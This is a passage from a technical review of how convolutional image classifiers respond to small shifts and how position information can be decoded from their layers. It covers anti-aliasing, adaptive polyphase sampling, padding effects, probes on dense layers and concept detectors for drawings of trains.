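The researchers applied the same tiny shift to every image, rather than searching for one that would fool the network, and people could not see the difference. Near-ties between categories do not fully explain the changes in prediction, since the probability of the top category in the PyTorch ResNet-50 changed by an average of 8.6 percentage points on the black background.

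These networks were not trained on small pictures surrounded by black, so the black border might have caused their sensitivity to shifts. Azulay and Weiss tested this by replacing the border with a smooth continuation of the picture's edges, and the networks remained sensitive. They also varied the size of the embedded picture. At about 220 pixels, close to the standard input size for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the top category changed in roughly 10% of cases. At about 100 pixels, it changed in roughly 30% of cases for the more modern networks.

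Azulay and Weiss attribute this pattern to the photographs in ImageNet. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Training on random crops moves the face only a little, so the network can succeed by learning to ignore shifts of large, roughly central faces. To test this explanation, they compared each test image with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, measuring similarity by ResNet-50's averaged features. Sensitivity to a one-pixel shift approached zero for images with close neighbours and 30% for the least typical images, even though all these images came from the shifted-square procedure, which matches training.

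Testing a concept detector only on well-composed photographs can be misleading. The activations may be stable on these photographs because the pictures resemble the training set, but much less stable when the same object is small or off-centre.

To test how sensitivity changes with depth, Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers and shifted the input by one pixel. The top category changed in fewer than 5% of cases for early layers and more often for deeper ones. Zeiler and Fergus's result would suggest the opposite trend, but they measured the distance between raw activations, which includes the movement of an early map. A classifier can compensate for that movement. The networks also differed. In the example images from VGG-16, the last maps were blurred and their sums stayed about the same under a shift. The two newer networks had sharper responses,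 some of which vanished when the object moved.

More varied training helps mainly within the range it covers. Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet-50 on pictures from CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 photographs in ten categories), randomly shrunk and moved on a black background, and another on enlarged and cropped pictures. Each became more stable for the kind of picture used in its training but showed no sign of a general tolerance of shifts. By contrast, a small AlexNet-style network without subsampling was perfectly stable at picture sizes not used in its training. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of its counterpart with subsampling. Removing subsampling works for such small images but requires a great deal of computation for large ones.

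According to *Lost in Translation* (2024), modern networks still struggle with small, realistic transformations of an image.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang tested whether his anti-aliased pooling, which blurs a map before subsampling it, reduces this sensitivity. He first used a 13-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, with wrap-around shifts so that no content left the image, and compared the shifted features with the features of the shifted image at each layer. Every layer before the first subsampling step was exactly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for even shifts, and the period doubled with each further pooling layer, as expected from the strides. With the blur, the features deviated much less from equivariance.

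Zhang's blur filters also made the network's answers more stable. Without shifted images in training, the ordinary network gave the same answer for two random shifts of an image 88.1% of the time, and its accuracy was 91.6% on unshifted images and 87.4% on shifted ones. The widest blur filter raised consistency to 98.1%, with 93.0% accuracy on both shifted and unshifted images. With shifted images in training, consistency was 96.6% for the ordinary network and 98.8% for the network with the widest filter.

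On ImageNet, Zhang took shifted crops from larger photographs, and the gains were smaller. The table shows his filter of width 5:

| | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.8% | 90.4% | 74.4% | 75.0% |

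Accuracy stayed level or rose, even though blurring removes information. The blur also adds 2.1 points of consistency without any new weights to learn. A bigger network helps less: ResNet-101 has about twice as many layers as ResNet-50 but is only 0.6 points more consistent.

Still, the blurred ResNet-50 classifies the two images differently in nearly 9% of the pairs. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the classification in about 15% of cases. The figure reached 20% for atypical images in the shifted-square test. Azulay and Weiss attribute these changes to the ReLUs after each subsampling step, which can reintroduce the aliasing that the blur removed.

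One of Zhang's side experiments suggests why training does not make networks stable under shifts on its own. When he trained the blur filter's weights, starting from the fixed values, accuracy held but consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The training objective rewards correct answers but does not explicitly reward stable ones.

### Choosing the sampling grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, avoid the problem with ReLU by making the subsampled maps identical instead of merely similar. An ordinary layer with a stride of two always keeps the same rows and columns. Their adaptive polyphase sampling chooses which ones to keep each time:

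1. Split the feature map into four coarser maps, one for each combination of even or odd rows with even or odd columns. Treat all channels the same way.
2. For each of the four candidates, add up the squares of all its entries across all channels.
3. Keep the candidate with the largest sum and discard the others.

A map with four rows and four columns, numbered from 0, shows the effect. It has a 3 in row 1, column 1, a 1 to the right of it and a 2 below it, with zeros elsewhere. The sums of squares before and after a shift of one column to the right are:

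| Candidate | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Even rows, even columns | 0 | 4 |
| Even rows, odd columns | 4 | 0 |
| Odd rows, even columns | 1 | 9 |
| Odd rows, odd columns | 9 | 1 |

Ordinary subsampling keeps the even rows and even columns, so its output is all zeros before the shift and contains a 2 afterwards. Adaptive sampling keeps the candidate with a sum of 9 both times. Its output contains a single 3, in the top left cell before the shift and the top right cell after it. The average is 0.75 in both cases.

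Shifting the image only reorders the candidates and moves some of them by one cell, so a selection rule that doesn't depend on their order always picks the same one. Convolutions and ReLUs then process the same values, and every later sampling layer can repeat the procedure. Global average pooling at the end removes the remaining shift. This invariance doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds before training and for images unlike those in the training set.

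It is exact under these conditions:

- The image shifts by whole pixels and wraps round, so that pixels leaving on one side return on the other.
- The convolutions use wrap-around padding instead of zeros.
- The network ends with global average pooling. A dense layer on flattened maps would still respond to the movement.
- No two candidates tie for the largest sum, which Chaman and Dokmanić consider very unlikely in practice.

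They report 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with wrap-around shifts and padding. Maps with an odd number of rows or columns can cause extra errors at the border. With ordinary padding and shifted crops, new content enters at the edge of the image, and its effects spread inwards through the layers. The method still does better than blurring in this case, but 100% consistency is no longer guaranteed.

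Adaptive sampling also doesn't make the network equivariant in the usual sense. In the example, the first one-pixel shift moves the 3 by one output cell, and the second doesn't move it. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) explains that how far the output moves depends on which candidate had the largest sum in the original image. This doesn't affect a classifier with global pooling, but a network that outputs an object's position would need a record of which candidate the layer kept.

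Singh and colleagues published the Gaussian-Hermite method in March 2026. It removes the movement inside each sampling layer by centring its description of a map on the map's largest value. They shifted a single 32 × 32 picture and measured the difference between the two downsampled versions, which was 2.77 for max pooling, 0.70 for blurring, 0.48 for adaptive polyphase sampling and 0.00 for their method. The 0.48 includes movement that global pooling would later remove, so it doesn't mean that polyphase sampling fails inside a complete classifier.

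Their results for whole networks confirm this:

| | CIFAR-10 consistency | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 consistency | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 90.9% | 92.0% | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Blurring | 98.1% | 94.3% | 90.5% | 76.9% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 100% | 94.5% | 100% | 77.1% |
| Gaussian-Hermite sampling | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 categories, Singh and colleagues' method is about one point more accurate than polyphase sampling with ResNet-18 and no more accurate with ResNet-20. In their timing test, both methods took about ten times as long as max pooling. They tested only small images, and their proof does not extend to a moving camera.

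One of their tests also shows that high consistency doesn't imply high accuracy. When they turned the CIFAR-10 images upside down, their network still gave each image the same category under every shift, but its accuracy was only 49.7%.

### Training with objects in one place

Biscione and Bowers tested much larger shifts. They resized each object to 50 × 50 pixels and placed it at the left edge of a black 224 × 224 canvas, halfway up. They trained the networks on objects in this one position, then tested them on the same objects all over the canvas. Because the test used no new objects, a drop in accuracy could only come from the change of position. The five datasets, which included handwritten digits, clothes and rendered three-dimensional objects, had ten categories each.

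Every network reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained position, but most of those trained from random weights failed a short distance away. AlexNet and VGG-16 performed at chance across the whole canvas, as expected if dense weights for other positions never receive a training signal. DenseNet-121, in which each layer has access to the outputs of earlier ones, was the only network that did well on most datasets. An anti-aliased VGG-16 and one with different zero padding did only slightly better than the unmodified version. Anti-aliasing, Zhang's remedy, reduces the jitter caused by subsampling, but it cannot train the dense weights for positions where no object has appeared.

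Biscione and Bowers got mixed results with global average pooling. When they added it after VGG-16's convolutional layers, the network reached 98% accuracy across the canvas. ResNet-50 has global average pooling by design but did poorly, with good and bad positions forming a checkerboard pattern. They suspect ResNet-50's strides are the cause but could not explain why VGG-16 did not have the same problem.

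The starting weights made the largest difference. Biscione and Bowers took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on objects at the left edge. All of them did better at new positions than the same networks trained from random weights. In a follow-up with 26 handwritten letters, VGG-16 recognised about 5% of the letters across the canvas when it started from random weights, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, and 84% when it started from ImageNet weights.

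ImageNet training includes random crops, which show the same kinds of object at many positions. To check whether varied positions were enough to teach a network to recognise a new object in different places, Biscione and Bowers replaced ImageNet with much simpler pictures. They trained VGG-16 first on handwritten letters placed all over the canvas, then on handwritten digits at the left edge only. It recognised 96.8% of the digits at other positions. A network can therefore learn from data to recognise a new object in places where it has never seen that object.

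Training a network on letters that together cover the whole canvas is not enough to make it recognise each letter everywhere. One experiment divided the canvas into nine areas and showed two letters in each. The network learned to recognise each letter only in the area where it had appeared. Another experiment showed the letters T to Z only in the upper right quarter and A to S only in the rest, with the same result. Even when some letters appeared everywhere, the network did not achieve full invariance for letters that had appeared only in one quarter. The network must be trained on the same categories at many positions, so that position stops being a clue to the category.

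Further training can reduce this invariance. A network trained on rendered objects across the whole canvas reached at least 95% accuracy. When Biscione and Bowers continued training it on the same kind of objects at the left edge, its accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6%. The penultimate layer's invariance score was below 0.2 for nearly all untrained networks, rose to near 1 after training on varied positions (0.83 on average for collections the network had not yet seen), and fell again after training at one position. Fitting a concept detector does not change the network's weights, so it cannot cause this loss. But if the network has been fine-tuned on centred objects, the detector may be working with activations that have become less invariant.

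### Averages in place of a flattened map

In April 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues used VGG-16 to test whether the choice between flattening and averaging matters for a network already trained on ImageNet. Their test covers 160 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so its accuracies are not comparable with those for the full collection. They shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction. To avoid black borders, they tiled copies of each photograph and moved the frame over the tiles, so every shift wraps around and the seam between two copies can cut through the object.

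The baseline has 5,243,040 trainable parameters, exactly the number in a single dense layer that connects flattened 8 × 8 × 512 maps to 160 categories, so it lacks the two 4,096-unit layers of a standard VGG-16. The other versions' parameter counts also fit a single classifier layer, and the convolutional weights stay fixed in every version. In effect, the experiment compares position-sensitive and translation-invariant probes on the same convolutional features, with object categories as the concepts.

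| Version | Inputs to the classifier layer | Trainable parameters | Average accuracy | Average loss under shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32,768 flattened activations | 5,243,040 | 64% | 0.09 |
| Flat | The same, plus 1,472 channel averages | 5,478,560 | 67% | 0.09 |
| Final | 512 averages of the last maps | 82,080 | 66.4% | 0.06 |
| Multi | 1,472 averages from five depths | 235,680 | 63.6% | 0.05 |

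The loss is the accuracy for the centred image minus the accuracy for the shifted one. It falls from 0.09 to 0.06 when averages of the last maps replace the flattened activations, and to 0.05 with averages from all five pooling stages. The Flat version receives the same averages plus the flattened activations, and its loss stays at 0.09. This suggests that the flattened inputs cause the extra sensitivity, because adding position-free information does not help while the classifier can also use position.

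The abstract combines the best figures of two versions, the accuracy loss of 0.05 from Multi and the accuracy of 66.4% from Final. Adding the average loss back to the average accuracy gives an accuracy on centred images of about 73% for Base, 72% for Final and 69% for Multi. Multi loses less accuracy than Base when images are shifted, but it is less accurate on centred images, and its average accuracy is no better. Final is the clearer improvement because it is nearly as accurate as Base on centred images and loses less when they are shifted.

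The claimed reduction in model size also needs a correction. The number of trainable parameters does fall by 98%, from 5.2 million to 82,080. But the abstract's 90% reduction in total parameters, from 138 million to 14 million, is relative to the standard VGG-16. The experiment's baseline has 20.0 million parameters and Final has 14.8 million, a reduction of 26%.

Averaging does not remove the effect of subsampling. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found a periodic rise and fall in accuracy in a small digit network. The same pattern appeared in the Multi version of VGG-16, as regular vertical bands of higher loss on larger digit images. These losses were at most about 0.04 for images of 128 × 128 pixels, compared with up to 1.0 for the baseline.

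## Experiments that read position back out of late layers

When an object moves, any resulting change in a layer's activations may be random or may depend systematically on the object's position. Measuring the distance between activations does not distinguish the two cases, but training a probe to predict the position does. Researchers have run this test on dense layers, channel averages and convolutional feature maps.

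### Two hundred objects on a white background

Lee and colleagues ran an exhaustive test on dense layers. They cut 200 objects out of photographs, 20 from each of ten categories such as cars, dogs, bananas and clocks. They scaled each object to patches of 125 × 125 and 75 × 75 pixels and placed each patch at every possible position on a white 224 × 224 image, so only the position differed among images of the same patch. A large patch fits in 100 × 100 positions and a small one in 150 × 150, which gives 6.5 million images in total.

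For each image they recorded the outputs of AlexNet's three dense layers before any ReLU. They did the same for the only dense layer of ResNet-50 and of MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices. All the networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each vector and the vector for the same object in the centre, and then repeated this with each of the four corners as the reference. They also trained two linear classifiers per object, one to tell whether the patch was in the left or right half of the image and one to tell top from bottom. These are the averages for the large patches:

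| | Similarity to centre | Similarity to top left | Left or right | Top or bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | 0.928 | 0.830 | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| AlexNet fc7 | 0.977 | 0.949 | 99.5% | 89.6% |
| AlexNet fc8 | 0.955 | 0.918 | 98.4% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.961 | 0.945 | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.954 | 0.931 | 98.9% | 88.4% |

A layer with exact position invariance would have a similarity of 1 and an accuracy of 50%. fc7 has a similarity close to 1, but its accuracy is far above 50%. Each column of positions accounts for 1% of an object's images, so an error rate of 0.5% is equivalent to half a column, which means the classifier finds the middle of the image almost to the pixel.

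Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on Zhang's anti-aliased networks. In the ordinary networks, similarity rose and fell in a grid pattern as the patch moved, and blurring removed or weakened this pattern. Blurring had little effect on how the activations reflected an object's overall position in the frame. For fc7, the similarity to the centre rose from 0.977 to 0.981, and the left-right classifier still reached 98.8%.

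### How similar vectors can reveal position

A layer with three units is enough to show how a similarity of 0.98 can go with perfect decoding. Suppose the same object produces these activations:

| Position | Activations | Similarity to centre | Output of a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (9, 4, 2) | 0.98 | 2 |
| Centre | (9, 4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Right | (9, 4, −2) | 0.98 | −2 |

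The first two activations are large and don't depend on position, so they dominate the cosine. The third is small but changes sign when the object crosses the middle. A linear probe can give the first two activations a weight of zero and read position from the third.

In fc7, a similarity of 0.977 corresponds to an angle of about 12 degrees between the vectors for the centred and moved object. The moved object's vector therefore has a component perpendicular to the centred one that is about 22% as long as its parallel component. The perpendicular component can vary across 4,095 dimensions, so it could encode a lot of information about position.

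We also can't tell from the 0.977 whether position has a small effect on fc7 compared with the object's identity. Biscione and Bowers's invariance score corrects for this, but it requires the similarity between different objects, which Lee and colleagues do not report.

### The gap between left-right and top-bottom

The vectors stayed more similar when an object moved horizontally than when it moved vertically. Lee and colleagues suspected that randomly mirroring the training images caused this, but AlexNets they trained briefly with and without mirroring showed no clear difference. Despite the greater similarity, horizontal position seemed easier for the classifiers to decode than vertical position. Lee and colleagues propose that fewer activations change when an object moves horizontally, but that these changes follow position more closely.

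The top-bottom accuracies are suspiciously regular, however. They fall between 88.4% and 90.0% for every network, layer and patch size, with a standard deviation of 12 or 13 points between the rounds of testing. Lee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits an object's images into five parts, trains on four of them and tests on the fifth, until each part has served as the test. They do not mention shuffling the images first. If the images stay in the order in which the patch moved, row by row, each part contains ten consecutive rows from the top half and ten from the bottom half:

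| Part used for testing | Rows | Rows that a classifier would get wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–10 and 51–60 | 51–55 | 75% |
| Second, third and fourth | 11–40 and 61–90 | None | 100% |
| Fifth | 41–50 and 91–100 | 46–50 | 75% |

In the first round, the training images include rows 50 and 61 but no rows between them. Even a perfect classifier can only put the boundary somewhere in this gap, and if the boundary falls in the middle, rows 51 to 55 are assigned to the top half. The fifth round has the same problem on the other side. The average accuracy is 90% with a standard deviation of 12.2 points, almost exactly what Lee and colleagues measured. The left-right test would not have this problem, because every part would contain all the columns. The ten-point difference therefore probably comes from how the images were split, and vertical position may be as easy to decode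 as horizontal position.

The design limits the result in two other ways. Each classifier deals with a single object, so its success doesn't show that the same direction in fc7 represents "left" for both dogs and clocks. On a white background, a classifier also only has to detect which side of the image isn't blank, which is much easier than finding an object in a cluttered photograph. Lee and colleagues call for tests with other backgrounds.

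### Adding and subtracting strawberries

Lee and colleagues also tested whether AlexNet's dense activations combine in the same way as pictures. They added or subtracted the activation vectors for images of strawberries in different places. Then they turned the results into pictures with DeePSiM, a model by Dosovitskiy and Brox that reconstructs images from AlexNet's activations.

In one example, subtraction should have removed the top two of three strawberries. With fc6 vectors it did, leaving one strawberry in the lower left on a noisy background. With fc7 and fc8 vectors, an extra strawberry appeared in the lower right, where none of the original images had one. In another example, addition gave the right arrangement of three strawberries for fc6 and fc7, but for fc8 the top left strawberry disappeared.

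The success with fc6 is the least surprising because, before its ReLU, fc6 is a weighted sum of the flattened feature maps plus a constant, so it preserves any addition that already holds in those maps. One ReLU separates it from fc7 and two from fc8, and after each one the addition may no longer hold. Lee and colleagues conclude that the deeper dense layers encode less spatial information. Their classifiers support this but show a much smaller decline, with left-right accuracy on the small patches falling from 99.7% in fc6 to 98.5% in fc7 and 96.6% in fc8. Some of the stray strawberries may come from DeePSiM, because it was not trained on sums or differences of vectors.

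### Reading positions from photographs

*Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets* uses ordinary photographs instead of images with blank backgrounds. The researchers ran the photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and recorded the fc6 activations. For each number they wanted to predict, they fitted a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

The researchers first used the linear models to predict the coordinates of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The models did far better than similar models fitted to the raw pixels, and about as well as the specialised methods of the time. The researchers estimate that the pooling and strides in AlexNet's first two convolutional layers reduced accuracy by about ten pixels. They recovered much of that accuracy by cropping the region around each group of predicted landmarks, running the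 crop through the network and predicting again.

Keypoints on 20 kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and sheep, were harder to predict than those on faces. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box. The models on fc6 got 27.8% right, compared with 33.3% for a method that searches conv5 features window by window. A method that combined older, hand-designed features with knowledge of where keypoints usually lie also did slightly better than the fc6 models. Much of a keypoint's position can be predicted without looking at the photograph, so this result is weaker evidence than the one for faces.

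The researchers also divided each image into a 30 × 30 grid and predicted from fc6 which kind of object occupied each cell. Their predictions scored 20.7 on average, compared with 47.5 for the best methods. The score was 44.0 for people and 33.8 for cars but almost zero for chairs and bicycles. So fc6 contains at least the rough location of large, common objects, even when the rest of the photograph is not blank.

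### Naming a grid cell from channel averages

Zero padding can let even channel averages encode position, and Islam and colleagues tested how much position information those averages can hold. They placed a small CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to predict which cell contained it. The last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and each channel's average was the score for its cell.

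In a second version, the network shuffled its channel averages at random before a final linear layer. A fixed rearrangement would make no difference, since the linear layer could learn it, so the order has to change from one pass to the next. They also trained both versions to name the object instead of the cell. With zero padding the accuracies were:

| Grid | Cell | Cell, shuffled | Cell, guessing | Object | Object, shuffled |
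|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 11.1% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 4.0% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 2.0% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the order of the channels, whereas the object's category largely does not. This contrast is less certain because the object task always has ten possible answers, while the position task has 49 on the 7 × 7 grid. On the 3 × 3 grid, which has nine cells, the shuffled network identifies the cell correctly more often than the object. Shuffling also leaves the set of values intact, so a network can still encode position in their total or spread, which would explain why 21.4% is ten times better than guessing.

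These networks learned to report location, so their scores say what the architecture can do, not what an ordinary classifier does. Islam and colleagues therefore also tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and another trained to label every pixel of a photograph. They kept the weights of both networks fixed and trained only a 1 × 1 convolution *W* on the last feature maps *z*, followed by an average over all *N* positions. Since both steps are linear, their order does not matter:

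$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_p W z(p) = W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p z(p)\right)$$

The readout is therefore a translation-invariant probe on the channel averages. It recovered the grid cell from both networks, while the version with shuffled channels failed. The averages had kept position information even in a network not trained to locate anything. Islam and colleagues show the accuracies in a graph but do not state in the text how close they came to 100%.

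### How far position information reaches from the border

If position information comes from the image border, it should fade towards the middle. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) measured how quickly it fades in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels and put each one in the top left or bottom right corner of a black 112 × 112 square. A classifier had to identify which corner the photograph was in. They then surrounded the square with more and more black, up to 512 pixels on each side, which moved both corners farther from the border.

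They compared networks with random weights, networks trained on ImageNet and networks trained on the location task itself. In the first two groups the convolutional weights stayed fixed. All of them could tell the corners apart when the border was near. A BagNet, whose units see only 33 × 33 pixels, failed when the border was far away. ResNet-18 still succeeded 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than any pixel in a standard 224 × 224 image. Training on ImageNet made position readable farther from the border than it was with random weights.

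*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* examines the position of every cell in a feature map instead of the position of an object. The researchers fixed the weights of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They then trained a single 3 × 3 convolution on feature maps from five depths to output the same smooth horizontal ramp from dark to bright for every photograph. The convolution has the same weights everywhere and no padding of its own, so it can produce the ramp only if the channel values already differ from left to right.

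The researchers scored the output by its rank correlation with the true ramp, which is 1 if all the cells are in the right order of brightness. The score was 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, but only 0.012 for the same convolution on raw pixels. On all-white images, which contain no clue to position, the scores rose to 0.873 for VGG-16 and 0.994 for ResNet-152.

Within VGG-16, the score rose with depth, from 0.101 for the first block to 0.657 for the last. Later blocks have more channels, which makes decoding easier, but the score still rose from 0.610 to 0.657 between the last two blocks, which both have 512. Removing the zero padding from the trained VGG-16 lowered the score for all five blocks combined from 0.742 to 0.381. This supports padding as the main source of position information, although VGG-16 was trained with padding, and removing it also disturbs the features in other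 ways.

### Position along the visual pathway

Position is easier to read from later layers, even though the pixels contain all the information. In a cluttered photograph, a linear model on the pixels can't separate the object from its surroundings. A late channel that responds to cars but not to trees or buildings has already separated them, so its activation peaks at the car's position.

Training on objects in varied positions may strengthen the effect. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, generated up to 100 million images, each with one object in a random position and pose on a random background. They trained some ResNets to name the object's category and others to estimate its distance, position or rotation. Networks trained on different tasks had very similar early and middle layers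 and diverged mainly in the last few layers. Xie and colleagues partly explain this similarity by their finding that when a property varies in the training images, a network learns to represent it better, even if the task does not require it, instead of becoming invariant to it.

This finding can be true even though Biscione and Bowers found that training on varied positions brought the penultimate layer's invariance score close to 1. Their score is based on cosine similarities, and in the toy layer above, position was still fully decodable at a similarity of 0.98.

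Neuroscientists from the same laboratory as Xie and colleagues had reported a similar trend in monkeys in 2016. They showed the animals 5,760 images of 64 objects on unrelated backgrounds while recording from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, a middle and a late stage of the ventral stream, the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Position, size and pose were all easier to decode from the inferior temporal cortex. A convolutional network trained to categorise objects showed the same pattern, and its top hidden layer gave the best results for every property.

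Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex are also known for tolerating changes in position, and *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* describes them as invariant to size, position and viewpoint. A neuron can respond more to faces than to cars wherever they appear, and still fire a little less when the face is on the left. It would count as tolerant by the usual standard, but a decoder that combines a hundred such neurons could recover the face's position.

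### Whether a network uses the position information

Information that a probe can decode may not affect the network's answer. If the toy layer's category score adds the first two activations and gives the third a weight of zero, the score is 13 at all three positions, even though the probe decodes position perfectly.

To find out whether a network uses position, one has to change the position or the channels that encode it, and then measure the effect on the task. Kayhan and van Gemert did the first with an artificial task. Their images contained a red block and a green block on a black background, and a small convolutional network had to say which was further left. In the training images, red-left pairs always appeared near the top and green-left pairs near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it:

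| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The wider padding applies every weight of a filter to every pixel, including those at the edge, so all positions are treated the same. Networks with no padding or ordinary zero padding had learned to answer by height and were nearly always wrong once the heights changed, even though they ended in global pooling and the task had nothing to do with height. A network can therefore come to depend on absolute position whenever position predicts the answer in its training images.

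Islam and colleagues removed channels from DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel. To choose the channels, they ran street scenes and their mirror images through the network, averaged each feature map, and ranked the 2,048 channels by how much the average changed between a scene and its mirror image. Setting the top 100 channels to zero lowered the network's mean intersection over union from 74.0% to 71.9%, while removing 100 random channels lowered it only to 73.4%. With 500 channels removed, the score was 64.7% for the top-ranked channels and 70.5% for random ones.

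The effect could also be local. Islam and colleagues identified channels that respond more strongly when pedestrians are on the left. Removing ten of these worsened the result in the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while removing ten right-side channels worsened it by 0.08 points. In three pedestrian detectors, removing 100 position channels raised the overall error more than removing 100 random ones, by varying amounts. For Faster R-CNN, the error rose from 30.3 to 34.4, compared with 31.9 for random channels. For CSP, it rose from 37.6 to 38.8, compared with 38.1.

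The ranking has two weaknesses. Mirroring a street image also reverses the direction every car faces, so a channel for left-facing cars would rank high without encoding position. Islam and colleagues addressed this by mirroring the network's filters as well, and removing the channels at the top of the new ranking still did more damage than removing random ones. The second weakness, which remains, is that the ranking uses absolute differences and so favours channels with large activations. Removing strongly active channels could hurt the network whatever they encode, so a fairer comparison would remove random channels about as active as the top-ranked ones.

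Labelling pixels and finding pedestrians both require position, so we would expect these networks to use it. Islam and colleagues extend their conclusion to object recognition, but they report channel-removal results only for segmentation and pedestrian detection. The evidence for ordinary image classification is less direct. In another experiment, they trained classifiers on two crops of each image and penalised differences between the channel averages. On CIFAR-100, this raised the share of shifted images that kept the same predicted category from 70.1% to 85.6% and left accuracy at 72.6%. On ImageNet, that share rose only from 89.5% to 90.2%, and accuracy from 69.7% to 70.1%. So some of the variation in the averages had affected the predictions without improving them, at least on CIFAR-100's smaller images.

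Kayhan and van Gemert's results with wider padding also support this. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with only 50 images per category, and the wider padding raised its accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full training set, the two kinds of padding performed about equally well. The wider padding also treats objects at the edge more evenly, which could account for part of the gain. But one would expect this pattern if networks learn accidental links between position and category when examples are scarce, and lose them after seeing enough objects in enough places.

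## Concept detectors trained on dense layers

Two series of experiments with detectors on dense layers are detailed enough to examine closely. One uses networks that recognise drawings of trains, and the other uses a network that recognises scenes such as kitchens and streets.

### Detecting parts of trains

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three convolutional networks on 25,000 images each. Each network learned to recognise one type of train and was right about 99% of the time on 10,000 test images. The images show simplified drawings of trains on photographic backgrounds. The wagons vary in number, length, wall thickness and contents, and some pixels are missing.

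An ontology defines the three types of train. Type A covers empty trains and war trains, which have a reinforced wagon and a passenger car. Type B covers passenger trains and long freight trains, and type C covers rural trains and mixed trains. A passenger car is a wagon with a circle inside, and a freight wagon holds other shapes. The networks learned only from the labels "type A", "type B" and "type C", with no labels for passenger cars.

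De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite then chose 11 concepts and trained mapping networks, their small concept detectors, to find each concept in each of the three networks. Each mapping network used 800 images for training, 200 for choosing between versions and 1,000 for testing. Half the images showed the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

They expected a network to contain the concepts that matter for its task, and defined relevance in logical terms. Let *T* be the rules of the ontology and *A* a list of known facts about a train *x*. Concept *C* is relevant to concept *D* if there is some list *A* for which

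$$(T,A)\not\models D(x) \quad\text{and}\quad (T,A\cup\{C(x)\})\models D(x)$$

and adding *C*(*x*) causes no contradiction. In other words, *A* alone does not settle whether *x* is a *D*, but *A* together with *C* does. For example, a mixed train has a passenger car, a freight wagon and an empty wagon. If we already know about the passenger car and the empty wagon, learning of a freight wagon settles the matter, so "has a freight wagon" is relevant to "mixed train".

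Detection accuracy was generally highest for relevant concepts and lowest for irrelevant ones. It ranged from 93.7% to 99.5% for the four best relevant concepts in each network. Reinforced wagons were easier to detect in the type A network, where they are relevant, and rural trains were easier to detect in the type C network. Open-roofed cars could not be detected in any of the networks, which fits this pattern.

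A concept's logical relevance predicts fairly well whether a detector will find it, but the training images also have an influence. "Has a long wagon" is relevant to type B but was harder to detect in the type B network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy, since the network could rely on "long train" and "passenger train" instead. "Long train" is irrelevant to type C but could still be detected in the type C network, because most type C trains in the images happen to be long.

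De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also compared the mapping networks with convolutional networks that learned the same concepts directly from pixels. They tried 22 designs for the pixel networks and varied the training set size up to about 1,000 images. The mapping networks usually did better, especially with few images. This is a practical argument for probing, although the type classifier had already been trained on 25,000 labelled images.

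The comparison covers only the four relevant concepts with the highest accuracies in each network. It does not establish whether 800 images would be enough to learn to detect open roofs from pixels. If they would not, the failure might be due more to the difficulty of the concept than to what the classifiers discarded. Training a detector on an early convolutional layer would help distinguish these explanations.

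### What the mapping networks received as input

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite gave each mapping network all the activations "fed to and produced in" the dense part, about 10,500 numbers. The activations fed to the dense part are the output of the convolutional part, so their results don't come from dense units alone.

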